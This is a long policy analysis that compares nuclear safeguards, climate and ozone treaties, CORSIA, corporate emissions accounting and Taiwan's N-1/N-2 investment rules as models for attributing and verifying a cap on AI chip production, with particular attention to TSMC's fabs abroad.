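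### What would work for wafers

Wafers are much easier to account for than uranium in one respect. The IAEA's glossary distinguishes plants that handle loose material, such as gas or powder, from those that hold it as separate items. Inspectors have to weigh and sample loose material, but they can count items. A wafer remains one object until back-end processing cuts it into chips, so a fab's books ought to balance exactly, after allowing for scrap.

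The nuclear rules can also protect trade secrets. If a process step is commercially sensitive, a state can ask the IAEA to draw a special material balance area around it, so that inspectors can do their accounting at the edge of that area. TSMC would presumably insist on something similar around its lithography and etching lines.

Effective kilograms would be worth copying too. A treaty that put 7nm and 2nm wafers under one cap would need to weight the newer ones more heavily, to reflect the extra computing power they provide. The uranium formula is crude, but governments have used it for half a century.

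The balance equation is less useful, because it was designed to find missing material. Suppose a fab starts the month with 4,000 wafers in process, receives 10,000 blanks, ships 9,700 finished wafers, scraps 300 and ends with 4,000, so nothing is missing. If it also brings in 500 blanks and ships 500 more finished wafers without declaring either, the closing stock is still 4,000 and the books still balance. But about 60 of the largest accelerator dies fit on a wafer, so the fab has made some 30,000 dies outside the cap, before rejects.

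Enrichment plants have the same weakness, since an operator could feed in undeclared uranium and remove the product between stocktakes. Cameras and surprise visits are meant to catch this. Inspectors would need both even more at a fab, and should also compare the fab's records of wafers received with the sales records of the companies that make blank wafers. If the cap covers only accelerators, inspectors would also have to check which chips are on the wafers.

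The bigger difference is in purpose, because safeguards under INFCIRC/153 do not limit how much uranium a state enriches. A state that doubles its output still complies if it declares all of it, and the model agreement requires the IAEA to avoid hampering a state's economic and technological development. A cap on chips would deliberately restrict that development, which would give governments a reason to understate production.

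The IAEA has verified a limit when states negotiated one separately. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran capped the country's stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kg, and inspectors reported when Iran exceeded the cap in 2019. Inspectors can therefore check a quota, though the agency could not make Iran comply. The cap applied to a single country with no foreign-owned enrichment plants, so nobody had a reason to dispute whose uranium it was.

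A chip treaty could not copy the voluntary offers of the nuclear-weapon states. If the United States could choose which fabs to open to inspectors, other governments would have no assurance about the plants in Arizona and Texas, and probably would not accept strict limits on their own plants.

Supplier conditions might transfer more easily. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and the Netherlands could require that wafers made on them go only to permitted uses. A wafer made in Phoenix would then appear in a Dutch record and count toward the American allowance. Uranium can appear in two records without trouble because neither counts against a quota. If the wafer counted against both countries' allowances, the world would reach its limits before making the agreed number of chips, unless negotiators had allowed for the double counting when they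 set the national figures.

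## Emissions treaties: national territory, and the ships and aircraft left out

Greenhouse gas emissions, like the uranium in a state's IAEA account, count toward the country where the plant is, whoever owns it. Tata Steel, an Indian company, owns the steelworks at Port Talbot in Wales, and while its blast furnaces ran, their carbon dioxide counted as British. Tata shut down the last one in September 2024. The same month, it started a large new furnace at Kalinganagar in eastern India, whose emissions count as Indian. Counting by the parent company's nationality would have put both plants' emissions in India's account, and the closure would not have changed Britain's total.

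Under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992, governments report their emissions in national inventories, using methods from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. *Reporting Guidance and Tables* (Sanz Sánchez, Bhattacharya and Mareckova, 2006), a chapter of the IPCC's guidelines, calls for inventories to include emissions "taking place within national territory and offshore areas over which the country has jurisdiction". This covers offshore oil and gas platforms, so emissions from a platform that a French company runs in Norwegian waters count as Norway's.

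The guidelines depart from a strict territorial rule in a few places. Carbon dioxide from road vehicles counts toward the country that sold the fuel, so a lorry that fills up in Luxembourg and drives across France adds to Luxembourg's total. Fishing boats follow a similar rule. Leaks from a pipeline that crosses a border count toward whichever country the leaking stretch is in. None of these exceptions depends on who owns the lorry, the boat or the pipeline.

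The reasons for the rule are mostly practical. The UNFCCC's *Possible revisions to the guidelines for the preparation of national communications* (1996) lists questions for judging any method of assigning emissions, starting with whether a state could control the emissions assigned to it, then whether the data would be precise enough, whether the method is fair, and whether it covers everything. For a steelworks, assigning emissions by territory does well on most of these. The host government can license the plant, tax its coal or close it, and it already collects figures on the fuel its industries burn. Each plant also stands in one country, so it appears only once across all the national inventories.

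### Fuel for ships and aircraft

A ship that takes on fuel in Rotterdam and burns it on the way to Shanghai emits most of its carbon dioxide on the high seas, outside any country's territory. Governments therefore report fuel for international voyages and flights, known as bunker fuel, separately from their national totals. As a result, the targets that industrialised countries accepted in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did not cover it. The reporting rules under the Paris Agreement of 2015 still keep bunker fuel out of the totals, according to UNFCCC's *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport*.

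In 1990 the two omitted sectors, international shipping and international aviation, each emitted roughly 440 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 2% of the world total. Emissions from bunker fuel sold in the Netherlands equaled nearly a quarter of Dutch national emissions, compared with under 2% in the United States.

In June 1996 the convention's secretariat gave governments eight options for dividing these emissions. A companion note, UNFCCC (1996), went through the difficulties of each for shipping:

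| Option | Who would take the emissions | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | No state is responsible for reducing them |
| 2 | All states, in proportion to their other emissions | It distorts the totals of landlocked states |
| 3 | The state where the fuel was sold | Ships can refuel elsewhere |
| 4 | The state of the transport company, of the vessel's registration, or of its operator | These are often different states |
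| 5 | The state of departure or arrival, or both | The sums are complex for ships with many stops |
| 6 | The state that the passengers or cargo leave or reach, or both | Nobody collects the figures |
| 7 | The state of the passenger's origin or the cargo's owner | Cargo can change owners during the voyage |
| 8 | The state whose waters or airspace the vessel is in | It leaves out the high seas |

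Option 4 is the nearest to a parent rule, and it is really three rules. A company in one country, which companies in other countries own, can register its ship in a second country, hire a management firm in a third and find its crew through an agency in a fourth. The secretariat's data on the world's cargo ships give very different national shares depending on which link counts:

| Country | Tonnage registered there, 1995 | Tonnage owned there, 1992 | Marine fuel oil sold there, 1993 |
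|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | 15.0% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Greece | 7.2% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| Japan | 3.9% | 13.3% | 7.9% |
| United States | 2.3% | 8.7% | 21.0% |
| Netherlands | Not listed | Not listed | 12.3% |

Assigning emissions to the country of registration would have been convenient, since ships already had to log their fuel deliveries and report them to that country. But a country like Panama has little responsibility for how the ships on its register operate. Of the three versions, the UNFCCC thought only the one based on the transport company's nationality gave national policy a chance of affecting emissions. Even that version looked odd for Greece and Norway, whose ships mostly carry goods between other countries and rarely return home.

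The secretariat was more hopeful about airlines, suggesting that an airline's own government might be well placed to make it use less fuel worldwide, through standards or taxes (UNFCCC 1996). But airlines merge, lease aircraft from one another and can move their base. A more basic problem, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options*, is that an airline from one country can carry passengers between two others.

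In December 1996 the convention's technical committee decided to treat how to divide emissions among countries separately from how to control them (UNFCCC 2005). It kept options 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for further work. The Dutch environmental consultancy CE Delft (2000) later calculated how much each of the eight original options would assign to individual countries. Governments have still not chosen an option.

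Part of the reason is that two principles conflict. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, applies its rules to all ships whatever their nationality, as CE Delft (2021) explains, whereas the climate convention requires more of rich countries than of poor ones. The two are hard to combine when shipowners can change flags. If Kyoto had counted emissions by registration, a Greek owner could have escaped Greece's target by re-registering a ship in Panama, which had no target.

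A submission in UNFCCC (1999) argued that governments had the order wrong and should agree on a policy before choosing how to allocate emissions. That seems right. A fuel tax, for example, works best with figures on fuel sales, while efficiency standards for an airline's fleet need figures by operator. The same reasoning explains why the United States and Japan counted chips by company in 1986, when the aim was to help foreign firms sell.

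The Kyoto Protocol passed the problem to the IMO and its counterpart for aviation, but the question of allocation stayed on the technical committee's agenda, where it had been since 1995. UNFCCC's *Chronological development under the SBSTA* records repeated postponements up to November 2025. At the meeting that month in Belém, the chair tried to close the item without discussion. China objected, and the delegates talked for 50 minutes, according to the *COP30 aviation report* by ATAG, an airline industry group. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reports that they postponed the item again in June 2026.

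The IMO has tried to regulate shipping emissions without dividing them among countries. Its planned Net-Zero Framework would combine a fuel standard with a price on emissions for ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume. Governments approved it in principle in April 2025 but postponed adopting it that October. They scheduled further talks for late November and early December 2026, according to PortNews' *COP31 fails to agree climate pact as IMO resumes shipping emissions talks* (2026).

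A fab is much easier to assign to a country than a ship because it stays in one place. The greater danger for a chip treaty is that negotiators might temporarily leave a difficult category, such as foreign-owned fabs, out of the totals. That exemption could easily last for decades, and it would make every chipmaker want its next fab to be foreign-owned.

### How CORSIA gives each airline a state

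The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, assigned every airline to a state but gave no state a share of the emissions. Under its Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), airlines offset part of their emissions by buying credits for reductions made elsewhere. The rules are in ICAO's *Annex 16* (2023).

The first step is to assign each flight to an airline. Flight plans usually contain a three-letter code, and the flight belongs to the airline that holds the code. If the plan contains only the aircraft's registration mark, the flight belongs to the operator whose licence (air operator certificate) lists that aircraft. If neither method works, the flight belongs to the aircraft's owner.

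Under CORSIA, an airline with a three-letter ICAO code is assigned to the state that requested the code. An airline without a code is assigned to the state that issued its certificate, and one with neither is assigned to the state where it is registered as a company. For example, ICAO's *CORSIA Aeroplane Operator to State Attributions* (2024) assigns Air Albania to Albania by its code and Air Algérie to Algeria by its certificate.

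The nationality of an airline's shareholders does not affect which state the airline is accountable to. Swiss is accountable to Switzerland, even though the German company Lufthansa owns it. A parent airline can combine its emissions account with a subsidiary's only if it owns the whole subsidiary, both companies are registered in the same state and that state agrees. On the same principle, the American company that runs TSMC's Phoenix fabs would be accountable to the United States, and TSMC could not combine that company's account with those of its fabs in Taiwan.

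When an airline moves to another state, its emissions move to that state's account only at the start of the next three-year compliance period. A chip treaty that counted plants by ownership could include the same delay. Without it, owners could move a year's output from one country's account to another by selling a stake in December.

Governments probably found the CORSIA rule easy to accept because it has few consequences. The scheme has no national caps. The airline's state checks its reports and enforces the rules, but the airline has to supply the credits. A flight adds to the credits owed only if the states of departure and arrival are both in the scheme, so Lufthansa and a foreign competitor face the same terms between the same two cities. In a chip treaty with national allowances, the choice of which state a plant counts toward would determine how many more chips that state could make,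 and governments would fight over it much harder.

### Counting by consumption

Port Talbot's mills still roll steel, but they now use slabs from abroad. Britain's inventory no longer includes the emissions from making the slabs, although British customers still buy the steel. The Montreal Economic Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the territorial method because an industrialised country can improve its record by moving production to an emerging economy without consuming any less.

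Consumption-based accounting starts with a country's territorial emissions, adds those from making its imports and subtracts those from making its exports. The Global Carbon Project, an international research group, estimates that in the early 2020s China's territorial emissions were about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and that its consumption-based emissions were about 10 billion, less than a tenth lower. Britain's territorial emissions were roughly 330 million tonnes, and its consumption-based emissions were roughly 500 million, about 50% higher.

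Defenders of the territorial method reply that a state can regulate only what happens on its territory. The British government can close a furnace in Wales but not one in Hebei. An importing country also may not know how much was emitted in producing what it buys. In 1996 the climate secretariat considered electricity trade and saw no obvious way for an importing country to work out the emissions without information from the exporter.

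Denmark had tried to get round this in its first report under the convention by estimating what its own power stations would have emitted if they had generated the electricity it imported in 1990. The adjustment raised its carbon dioxide figure for that year by about 12%, which would make a later percentage cut easier to reach.

Even with the exporter's help, the emissions figure for traded electricity depends on which power station made it. Suppose a country gets 90% of its power from nuclear plants and 10% from coal, but burns extra coal whenever a neighbour buys electricity. If officials use the average mix, they count only a tenth of the coal emissions that each imported unit caused.

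The argument about territory has weakened since then. Since January 2026, companies that import steel, cement, aluminium and some other goods into the European Union have owed a charge based on the emissions from making them. This lets the EU put a price on emissions from foreign plants it cannot regulate directly. The charge works only for goods that Europeans buy, and it still depends on reliable figures from the foreign plants.

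For AI chips, the consumption method would count an accelerator made in Phoenix toward the country whose data centre installs it. That might suit an agreement on how much computing power each country may have, but it suits a limit on production less well, because inspectors would have to follow millions of chips to their buyers.

### The Montreal Protocol's limits on production

Unlike the climate treaties, which limit emissions, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits production, so it is probably the closest treaty in force to a cap on chips. It first targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, which they used in fire extinguishers. Both destroy the ozone layer.

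The amended treaty defines a country's production as the amount it makes, minus what it destroys by approved methods and what factories use up as raw material for other chemicals. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. Industrialised countries had a limit on each, based on their own 1986 figures. A 1992 revision required them to cut CFC production to 25% of the 1986 level from 1994 and end it from 1996, with a few exceptions such as supplies for developing countries.

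The limits apply to weighted tonnes, because some chemicals do more damage than others. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as one tonne, and a tonne of CFC-113 as 0.8. A country that makes 1,000 tonnes of each has used 1,800 tonnes of its limit.

The treaty sets limits for states, regardless of who owns the factories. Each government reports what the factories in its country make. Du Pont, an American company and the largest producer of CFCs, also made them in Canada and the Netherlands, and its Canadian output counted toward Canada's limit.

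As the limits fell, this became awkward for such companies. A company with half-empty plants in two countries would prefer to close one and fill the other, but the remaining plant's output could then exceed its host's limit. The treaty therefore allows one state to transfer part of its production limit to another, provided that their total production stays within their combined limits. Both governments must notify the treaty's secretariat of the transfer's terms and period. The original text allowed such transfers, for "industrial rationalization", only if at least one of the two states had made less than 25,000 weighted tonnes in 1986. Governments dropped that condition in 1990.

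For example, suppose a company owns the only CFC plant in country B and another plant in country A. In 1986 each country consumed exactly what it made. When the limit falls to 25%, the plant in B has become too small to be worth running, so the company closes it and the two governments agree to a transfer. All figures are in weighted tonnes a year:

| | Country A | Country B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
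| Production in 1986 | 40,000 | 12,000 | 52,000 |
| Production limit from 1994 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 13,000 |
| Limit after the transfer | 13,000 | 0 | 13,000 |
| Actual production | 13,000 | 0 | 13,000 |
| Trade between the two | 3,000 exported | 3,000 imported | |
| Consumption | 10,000 | 3,000 | 13,000 |

The world makes no more CFCs than before, and customers in B get the same amount. But Country B has lost a factory, and its government could have refused the transfer. The company cannot make the transfer on its own, even though it owns both plants.

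The same clause would be useful in a chip treaty based on territory. If TSMC's fabs in Arizona threatened to push the United States over its limit, Taiwan could transfer some of its own allowance. This would give Taiwan a say in TSMC's expansion abroad without a parent rule, but only when the United States had no allowance to spare.

Governments would probably be less generous with chip allowances than they were with CFC limits. They meant to abolish CFCs, and the main producers were already developing substitutes, so an allowance was worth having for only a few years. An allowance to make AI chips would become more valuable as demand grew.

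The Montreal Protocol also relies on governments' own reports and has no inspectors. Scientists announced in 2018 that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than it should, and the next year they traced much of the new emissions to eastern China. Undeclared chips could not be detected this way, because they would leave no trace in the air.

### Company accounts and a 70/30 joint venture

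Companies that publish their own emissions have to decide which plants to include. Most follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a voluntary standard from two non-profits, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. Under the 2004 edition of its corporate standard, a company can choose to count emissions by equity share or by control.

Under the equity share approach, a company counts a plant's emissions in proportion to its ownership of the plant. Under the control approach, it counts all emissions from the plants it controls and none from the others. A company has financial control if it directs the plant's policies in order to profit from it, and operational control if it has full authority over how the plant runs.

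Take a joint venture that emits 100,000 tonnes a year, in which company A holds 70%, as TSMC does in Dresden, and company B holds 30%:

| Method | Company A counts | Company B counts |
|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 70,000 tonnes | 30,000 tonnes |
| Financial control, held by A alone | 100,000 tonnes | 0 |
| Financial control, held jointly | 70,000 tonnes | 30,000 tonnes |
| Operational control, with A running the plant | 100,000 tonnes | 0 |
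| Operational control, with B running the plant | 0 | 100,000 tonnes |

The partners can choose different methods. If A uses control and B uses equity share, they report 130,000 tonnes between them. If A uses equity share and B uses control, they report only 70,000, and the other 30,000 appear in neither account. This does little harm in voluntary reports, since the host country's inventory still includes the whole 100,000 tonnes.

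In a production treaty based on ownership, no other account would correct the error, so every state would have to use the same method. Under equity share, someone would at least have to sell shares before output could move to another country's account. Under operational control, the partners could move a fab's entire output by signing a new management contract.

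## Taiwan's N-2 rule: a home state's hold on fabs abroad

TSMC runs its own fabs in Arizona and Japan, so a count based on operational control would assign their output to Taiwan. The Taiwanese government has some power over TSMC because it must approve the company's large investments abroad. Officials often describe how they use that power with a rule of thumb, N-1 or, more recently, N-2.

N is the most advanced node in Taiwan. Under N-1, a Taiwanese company's fabs abroad must stay at least one generation behind it, as Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan Government* explains. Under N-2, they must stay two behind. TSMC now makes 2nm chips in Taiwan, so N-1 would let its Arizona fabs make 3nm chips, while N-2 would limit them to the 5nm generation, which includes 4nm. When Taiwan moves up a generation, the limit abroad does too. Neither version limits how many chips a fab abroad may make.

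The rule's purpose is partly military. Many Taiwanese believe that other countries will help defend the island because they need its chips, and call this protection the "silicon shield". If TSMC's best fabs were in Arizona, those countries would have less reason to defend Taiwan.

### How much of this is law

Neither N-1 nor N-2 is in a statute. The closest law is Article 22 of the Industrial Innovation Statute, which parliament amended in April 2025. Until then, a company needed advance approval only to invest more than NT$1.5 billion (about US$46 million) abroad, according to Taipei Times (2025). The amended article also lets the economy ministry require approval for investments in particular countries, industries or technologies.

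The ministry can refuse an investment, or attach conditions, if it would affect national security, harm the economy or interfere with Taiwan's international agreements. It can also refuse a company that has an unresolved major labour dispute. If one of these problems appears after the plant has opened, the ministry can order the company to correct it and, in serious cases, to withdraw the investment.

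The text of the new Article 22, in the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Industrial Innovation Statute* (2025), does not mention generations, although some news outlets, including TechSpot, reported that the amendment had put N-1 into law. The article leaves the ministry to list the technologies that need approval, and the ministry could then use N-1 as its own test for granting it. Parliament left the cabinet to decide when the article and its penalties would take effect, which TechSpot expected to be late 2025 at the earliest.

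The fines are tiny for a company of TSMC's size, and an order to withdraw would be a much more serious threat. The fine for investing without approval is NT$50,000 to NT$1 million, rising to as much as NT$10 million (about US$308,000) for repeat offences. In July 2026 the ministry approved a US$20 billion transfer from TSMC to its Arizona subsidiary (Han, 2026, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*), which is about 65,000 times the largest fine.

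In 2022 parliament extended a separate law, the National Security Act, to cover trade secrets behind "national core key technologies". The government published its first list of these at the end of 2023. The list now has 32 entries, with chip technology at its core, according to UDN's *晶片國安法列優先法案 台積電前工程師：避免錯誤政治判斷影響外流*. The law mainly targets spies and employees who leak secrets. A company that installs its own process in its subsidiary's fab isn't stealing anything, so the law probably does not stop TSMC from building abroad.

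Taiwan does have written rules on chip technology for investment in China. The economy ministry's 2002 guidelines send investments in strategic technologies to a special task force, which may include the national security agencies (Lee 2025, *Corporate Double Exposure*). Kung Ming-hsin, the current economy minister, says the generation gap comes from the rules for China.

| Measure | Status | What it controls | Generation gap |
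|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Innovation Statute, Article 22 | Statute | Investment abroad, by country, technology or amount | None |
| National Security Act and its list | Statute and government list | Trade secrets in core technologies | None |
| Rules for chip investment in China | Ministry regulation | Taiwanese chip plants in China | Yes, according to Kung |
| N-1 or N-2 for other countries | Officials' statements | Which nodes may go abroad | One or two, depending on the official |

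### Fifteen months of different answers

Officials changed their account of what applied to the United States several times between November 2024 and February 2026.

In November 2024, days after Donald Trump won his second term, then economy minister J.W. Kuo told parliament that TSMC "cannot produce 2-nanometer chips overseas currently". Taipei Times added that Taiwanese law kept chipmakers' foreign plants at least one generation behind their plants in Taiwan. Two months later, Kuo dismissed these restrictions as "old rules" and said private businesses should make their own decisions. Data Center Dynamics reported that the government had lifted the restriction, although Kuo seems to have announced a change in attitude more than in the law.

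The question arose again in March 2025, when TSMC promised to invest another $100 billion in Arizona. Kuo now told legislators that Taiwan would stay one generation ahead of its investments overseas, and that the government could block TSMC's plan if it endangered security, according to Taiwan News. The same month Liu Chin-ching, head of the National Development Council, the cabinet's planning agency, confirmed that N-1 applied to the American investment. The premier, Cho Jung-tai, supported Liu, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025). But *Taiwan reassures on advanced chip review rules*, by Chuang and Hsiao, reports that officials were also assuring the industry that the restrictions targeted China, not the United States.

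Parliament passed the amendment the next month without settling the matter. On 18 December 2025, deputy science minister Lin Faa-jeng told a parliamentary committee that the government follows N-2, according to TVBS News. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* described N-2 as a stricter rule that Taiwan was considering to replace N-1, but Lin spoke as though it already applied. Lin's agency, however, does not approve investments.

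Seven weeks later, Kung, the new economy minister, took a different position. He said Taiwan required a technology gap only for investment in China.

### 3nm goes to Kumamoto

Kung was answering questions about Japan on 5 February 2026. TSMC's chief executive had told the Japanese prime minister that day that the second Kumamoto fab would make 3nm chips. The planned investment rose from $12.2 billion to $17 billion, according to *TSMC to hold first board meeting in Japan* (Pan, Mazzetta and Huang, 2026).

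Press reports of Kung's press conference differ slightly. UDN's *台積電熊本二廠導入3奈米 龔明鑫：增加1廠提高先進製程2％海外占比* quotes the minister as explaining that the gap between processes in Taiwan and abroad arises by itself, because TSMC develops each process in Taiwan and exports it only after mass production has succeeded there. 廖's *我半導體赴美關鍵技術N-2* gives a similar account, in which Kung adds that the law need not compel what already happens. But a second article from UDN (聯合新聞網) reports him as saying that officials do in practice ask for the gap in other countries too. All three reports could be accurate if reviewers raise the gap informally when a company applies, but no rule obliges them to refuse if it is missing.

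TSMC had not yet applied when Kung spoke, and the ministry approved the change the following month. 3nm was then one generation behind the 2nm process already running in Taiwan, so the approval met N-1. It met N-2 only if officials were looking ahead to December 2028, when the Kumamoto fab should start production and TSMC expects to be making 1.4nm chips in Taiwan.

Taiwan may not have given up much. TrendForce's *TSMC's Kumamoto 3nm Upgrade Highlights Overseas Output Reportedly Hitting 20% by 2028* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese newspaper expects TSMC's largest customers to have mostly moved to 2nm by then. Kumamoto would take over older 3nm orders, and a big fab in Taiwan could switch to newer processes. Still, less than two months after Lin stated the N-2 rule in parliament, the minister responsible for approvals told reporters that the rule did not apply to Japan.

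### Who decides what a generation is

Applying the N-2 rule requires deciding where one process generation ends and the next begins, but Article 22 does not define a generation. TSMC names its own processes and sells several variants of each generation. N5 and N4 belong to one generation, and N3B, N3E and N3P belong to the next.

A16 is the hard case for the N-2 rule. TSMC planned to have two flagship processes from late 2026, N2P for consumer chips and A16 for power-hungry ones such as AI accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*. The name A16 suggests a new 1.6nm generation, but the process is technically N2P with the power supply moved to the back of the wafer, which makes it look more like a variant of 2nm.

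Lin's example does not settle the question. Lin said that if TSMC developed a 1.2nm or 1.4nm process at home, it could take 1.6nm abroad. The 1.6nm process is two steps behind 1.2nm, with 1.4nm in between, but only one step behind 1.4nm, which would be N-1. In both cases Lin seems to treat 1.6nm as a separate generation, which is the reading that favours TSMC.

The table assumes that TSMC keeps to its schedule of A16 in the second half of 2026 and A14, the 1.4nm process, in 2028. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC will move equipment into the third Arizona fab in September 2027. The second fab should take about a year from equipment move-in to volume production, so the third could start volume production in the second half of 2028.

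| Fab | Node and start | Best node in Taiwan by then | Generations behind if A16 is a kind of 2nm | Generations behind if A16 is separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | 4nm, late 2024 | 3nm | 1 | 1 |
| Arizona, second | 3nm, second half of 2027 | A16 | 1 | 2 |
| Arizona, third | 2nm, perhaps late 2028 | A14 | 1 | 2 |
| Kumamoto, second | 3nm, December 2028 | A14 | 2 | 3 |

The second and third Arizona fabs comply with N-2 only if A16 counts as a separate generation. If it did not, and A14 were a year late, the third fab could open with the same generation as Taiwan's most advanced fabs, which would break N-1 as well.

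Whether a fab complies also depends on when the gap is measured. The first Arizona fab was one generation behind when it opened, and two behind about a year later, once TSMC began making 2nm chips in Taiwan. A company could meet the limit by waiting a few months or by giving its next process at home a new name.

### Has the rule ever stopped a fab?

Taiwan is not known to have refused TSMC a fab in the United States, Japan or Europe because the node was too new. In November 2024, when Minister Kuo ruled out 2nm production abroad, TSMC was not planning any before 2028 anyway.

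Since then TSMC has sped up in Arizona, and Taiwan's government has allowed it. The second fab was due to make 3nm chips in 2028 and should now do so in 2027. The $20 billion transfer went through in July 2026.

TSMC also has its own good reasons to start each process in Taiwan. Most of its research staff are there, and the people who developed a new process are best placed to fix its problems. Kuo said in March 2025 that companies "will not move their most advanced processes abroad", whatever the rules. If that is right, N-2 mostly describes the timetable TSMC would follow anyway.

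But a lack of refusals is weak evidence, because a company that knows what the reviewers want will not file an application they would reject, and any bargaining would take place in private. The rule might also help TSMC when American officials press it to move faster, because the company can say that Taipei would not allow it. The rule would only really be tested if TSMC wanted to launch a process in Arizona and Taiwan at the same time, and it has shown no sign of wanting to.

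Officials' language became looser in 2026. After TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona in July, the cabinet said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). In October, when Elon Musk wanted TSMC's help with a planned chip plant called Terafab, Kung said that TSMC would never transfer its core technology to outsiders, as SETN's *快訊／馬斯克想要台積產能 龔明鑫說話了！* reports. That statement does not rule out transfers to TSMC's own subsidiary in Arizona. As of December 2026, the working rule seems to be that a new process starts in Taiwan and goes abroad when TSMC is ready, subject to a review that has so far allowed its American and Japanese projects.

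### South Korea and Samsung's fab in Taylor

South Korea's law is firmer than Taiwan's but does not require a generation gap between fabs at home and abroad. Under the Industrial Technology Protection Act of 2006, the government lists national core technologies, which include foundry processes of 30nm and below. A company needs the industry minister's approval to transfer a listed technology abroad if the state helped fund it. If the company funded it alone, it must notify the ministry, which can still forbid the transfer on national security grounds. A 2022 law added a list of strategic technologies that need approval regardless of who funded them.

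The ministry decides case by case and can bargain. In 2017 it spent about five months reviewing LG Display's plan to make OLED screens in Guangzhou, China. It then approved the plant on several conditions, including that the company make its next investment in South Korea.

Samsung's fab in Taylor is to run a 2nm process, its most advanced. South Korea's list of core technologies covers any process Samsung might want to use there, so Seoul had the power to review the transfer. It may have set other conditions, but it evidently did not require the fab to lag behind those in South Korea. Under N-1, Taylor could not make 2nm chips until Samsung started 1.4nm production in South Korea, which in 2025 the company expected to do in 2029. Under N-2, Taylor could make nothing newer than 4nm chips, and Tesla would have to get its 2nm chips elsewhere.

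TSMC leads the industry and has customers waiting for its newest process, wherever the fab is. Samsung is a distant second and needs American customers, so a strict technology gap between its home and overseas fabs would hurt the company more than it protected South Korea. South Korea also has a defence treaty with the United States and American troops on its soil, so it does not depend on its fabs for security as Taiwan does.

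### A limit on quality, not on quantity

For a cap on AI chips, the main weakness of N-1 and N-2 is that a fab can make up for older technology by producing more wafers. If each new generation gave 1.5 times as much computing power per wafer (an illustrative figure), a wafer two generations behind would provide 1 / 1.5², or 44%, of the newest wafer's computing power. A fab abroad would then need 90,000 older wafers a month to match 40,000 of the newest in Taiwan, and N-2 would not stop TSMC from building such a fab.

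TSMC was still discussing a role in Terafab in October 2026, and the parties have agreed nothing. Analysts at the research firm Morningstar roughly estimated that matching the project's full scale would triple TSMC's effective capacity, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*. About two-thirds of the company's capacity would then be in Texas, which N-2 would allow if the node was old enough.

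Taiwanese ministers discuss the quantity of production in forecasts. The economy ministry estimated early in 2026 that Taiwan would have about 85% of production at nodes below 5nm in 2030 and the United States 15%, and that the split would be 80% and 20% by 2036. Kumamoto would add only one or two percentage points to the overseas share. In July, after Trump reportedly said that the United States would reach half of the chip market, Kung replied that TSMC was building or planning 16 plants in Taiwan, including packaging plants, and that America could never match that number (CNA's *經長：台積電在台灣將建16座廠 美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026)). No law obliges TSMC to meet these forecasts, and the percentages predate its extra $100 billion for Arizona. Washington has been pressing for 40%.

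Taiwan has previously limited how many fabs its chipmakers could build abroad, but only in China. In 2002 it first let them build fabs there for 8-inch wafers, and it capped the number at three up to 2005.

The opposition Kuomintang has proposed a Chip Security Act that would restrict chipmakers' expansion into any country. It would write N-1 into law, cap the share of capacity and investment that chipmakers may put abroad, and require parliament's consent before core technology leaves Taiwan (UDN's *防科技業、護國神山外移 國民黨提「晶片國安法」列優先法案*). Minister Kung opposes the bill, arguing that if companies could not use technology abroad that they had developed in Taiwan, they would develop it abroad instead, and Taiwan would lose its silicon shield (UDN's *藍擬推晶片國安法草案 經長：若嚴格限制恐致反效果*). In May the Kuomintang was still promoting the bill. The leader of the smaller Taiwan People's Party called its direction worth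 discussing, while a legislator from the governing party suspected that its real aim was to hinder the chip trade with friendly democracies (UDN's *藍盼推「晶片國安法」保障晶片製程 綠憂不安好心*).

If Taiwan let its chipmakers have at most 20% of their capacity abroad, their foreign fabs could make at most a quarter as many wafers as their Taiwanese ones (20/80). A treaty that froze production on Taiwanese territory at 200,000 wafers a month would then also cap TSMC's foreign fabs at 50,000, even if the United States had plenty of allowance left.

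For now, packaging is probably Taiwan's best means of limiting the number of AI chips from Arizona. Wafers made in Phoenix still go to Taiwan to be packaged, and the government could stop them there. This control is temporary, because the $20 billion that the ministry approved in July was partly for an advanced packaging plant in Arizona. Taiwan also plans to add advanced chips and AI servers to its list of controlled exports, which would make unauthorised shipments to China a crime.

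### Does control justify the parent rule?

One argument for counting TSMC's Phoenix fabs as Taiwanese is that Taiwan has control over them. The climate secretariat applied the same test in 1996, when it considered whether a state could control the emissions it was held responsible for. Taiwan can refuse TSMC's investments, attach conditions to them and, in serious cases, order the company to withdraw. The head of the National Development Council also represents the government on TSMC's board. Few home states have as much power over a company's foreign plants.

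TSMC's insistence on running its own fabs strengthens the argument. Musk had said his companies would build and operate Terafab themselves. A week later, TSMC's chief executive told analysts that "the fab has got to be run by TSMC". A country that wants TSMC's processes has to accept TSMC's management, and TSMC has to stay on good terms with Taipei. On this view, counting plants by the parent company's nationality would hold the right government responsible, because a host state can close a fab but cannot upgrade it.

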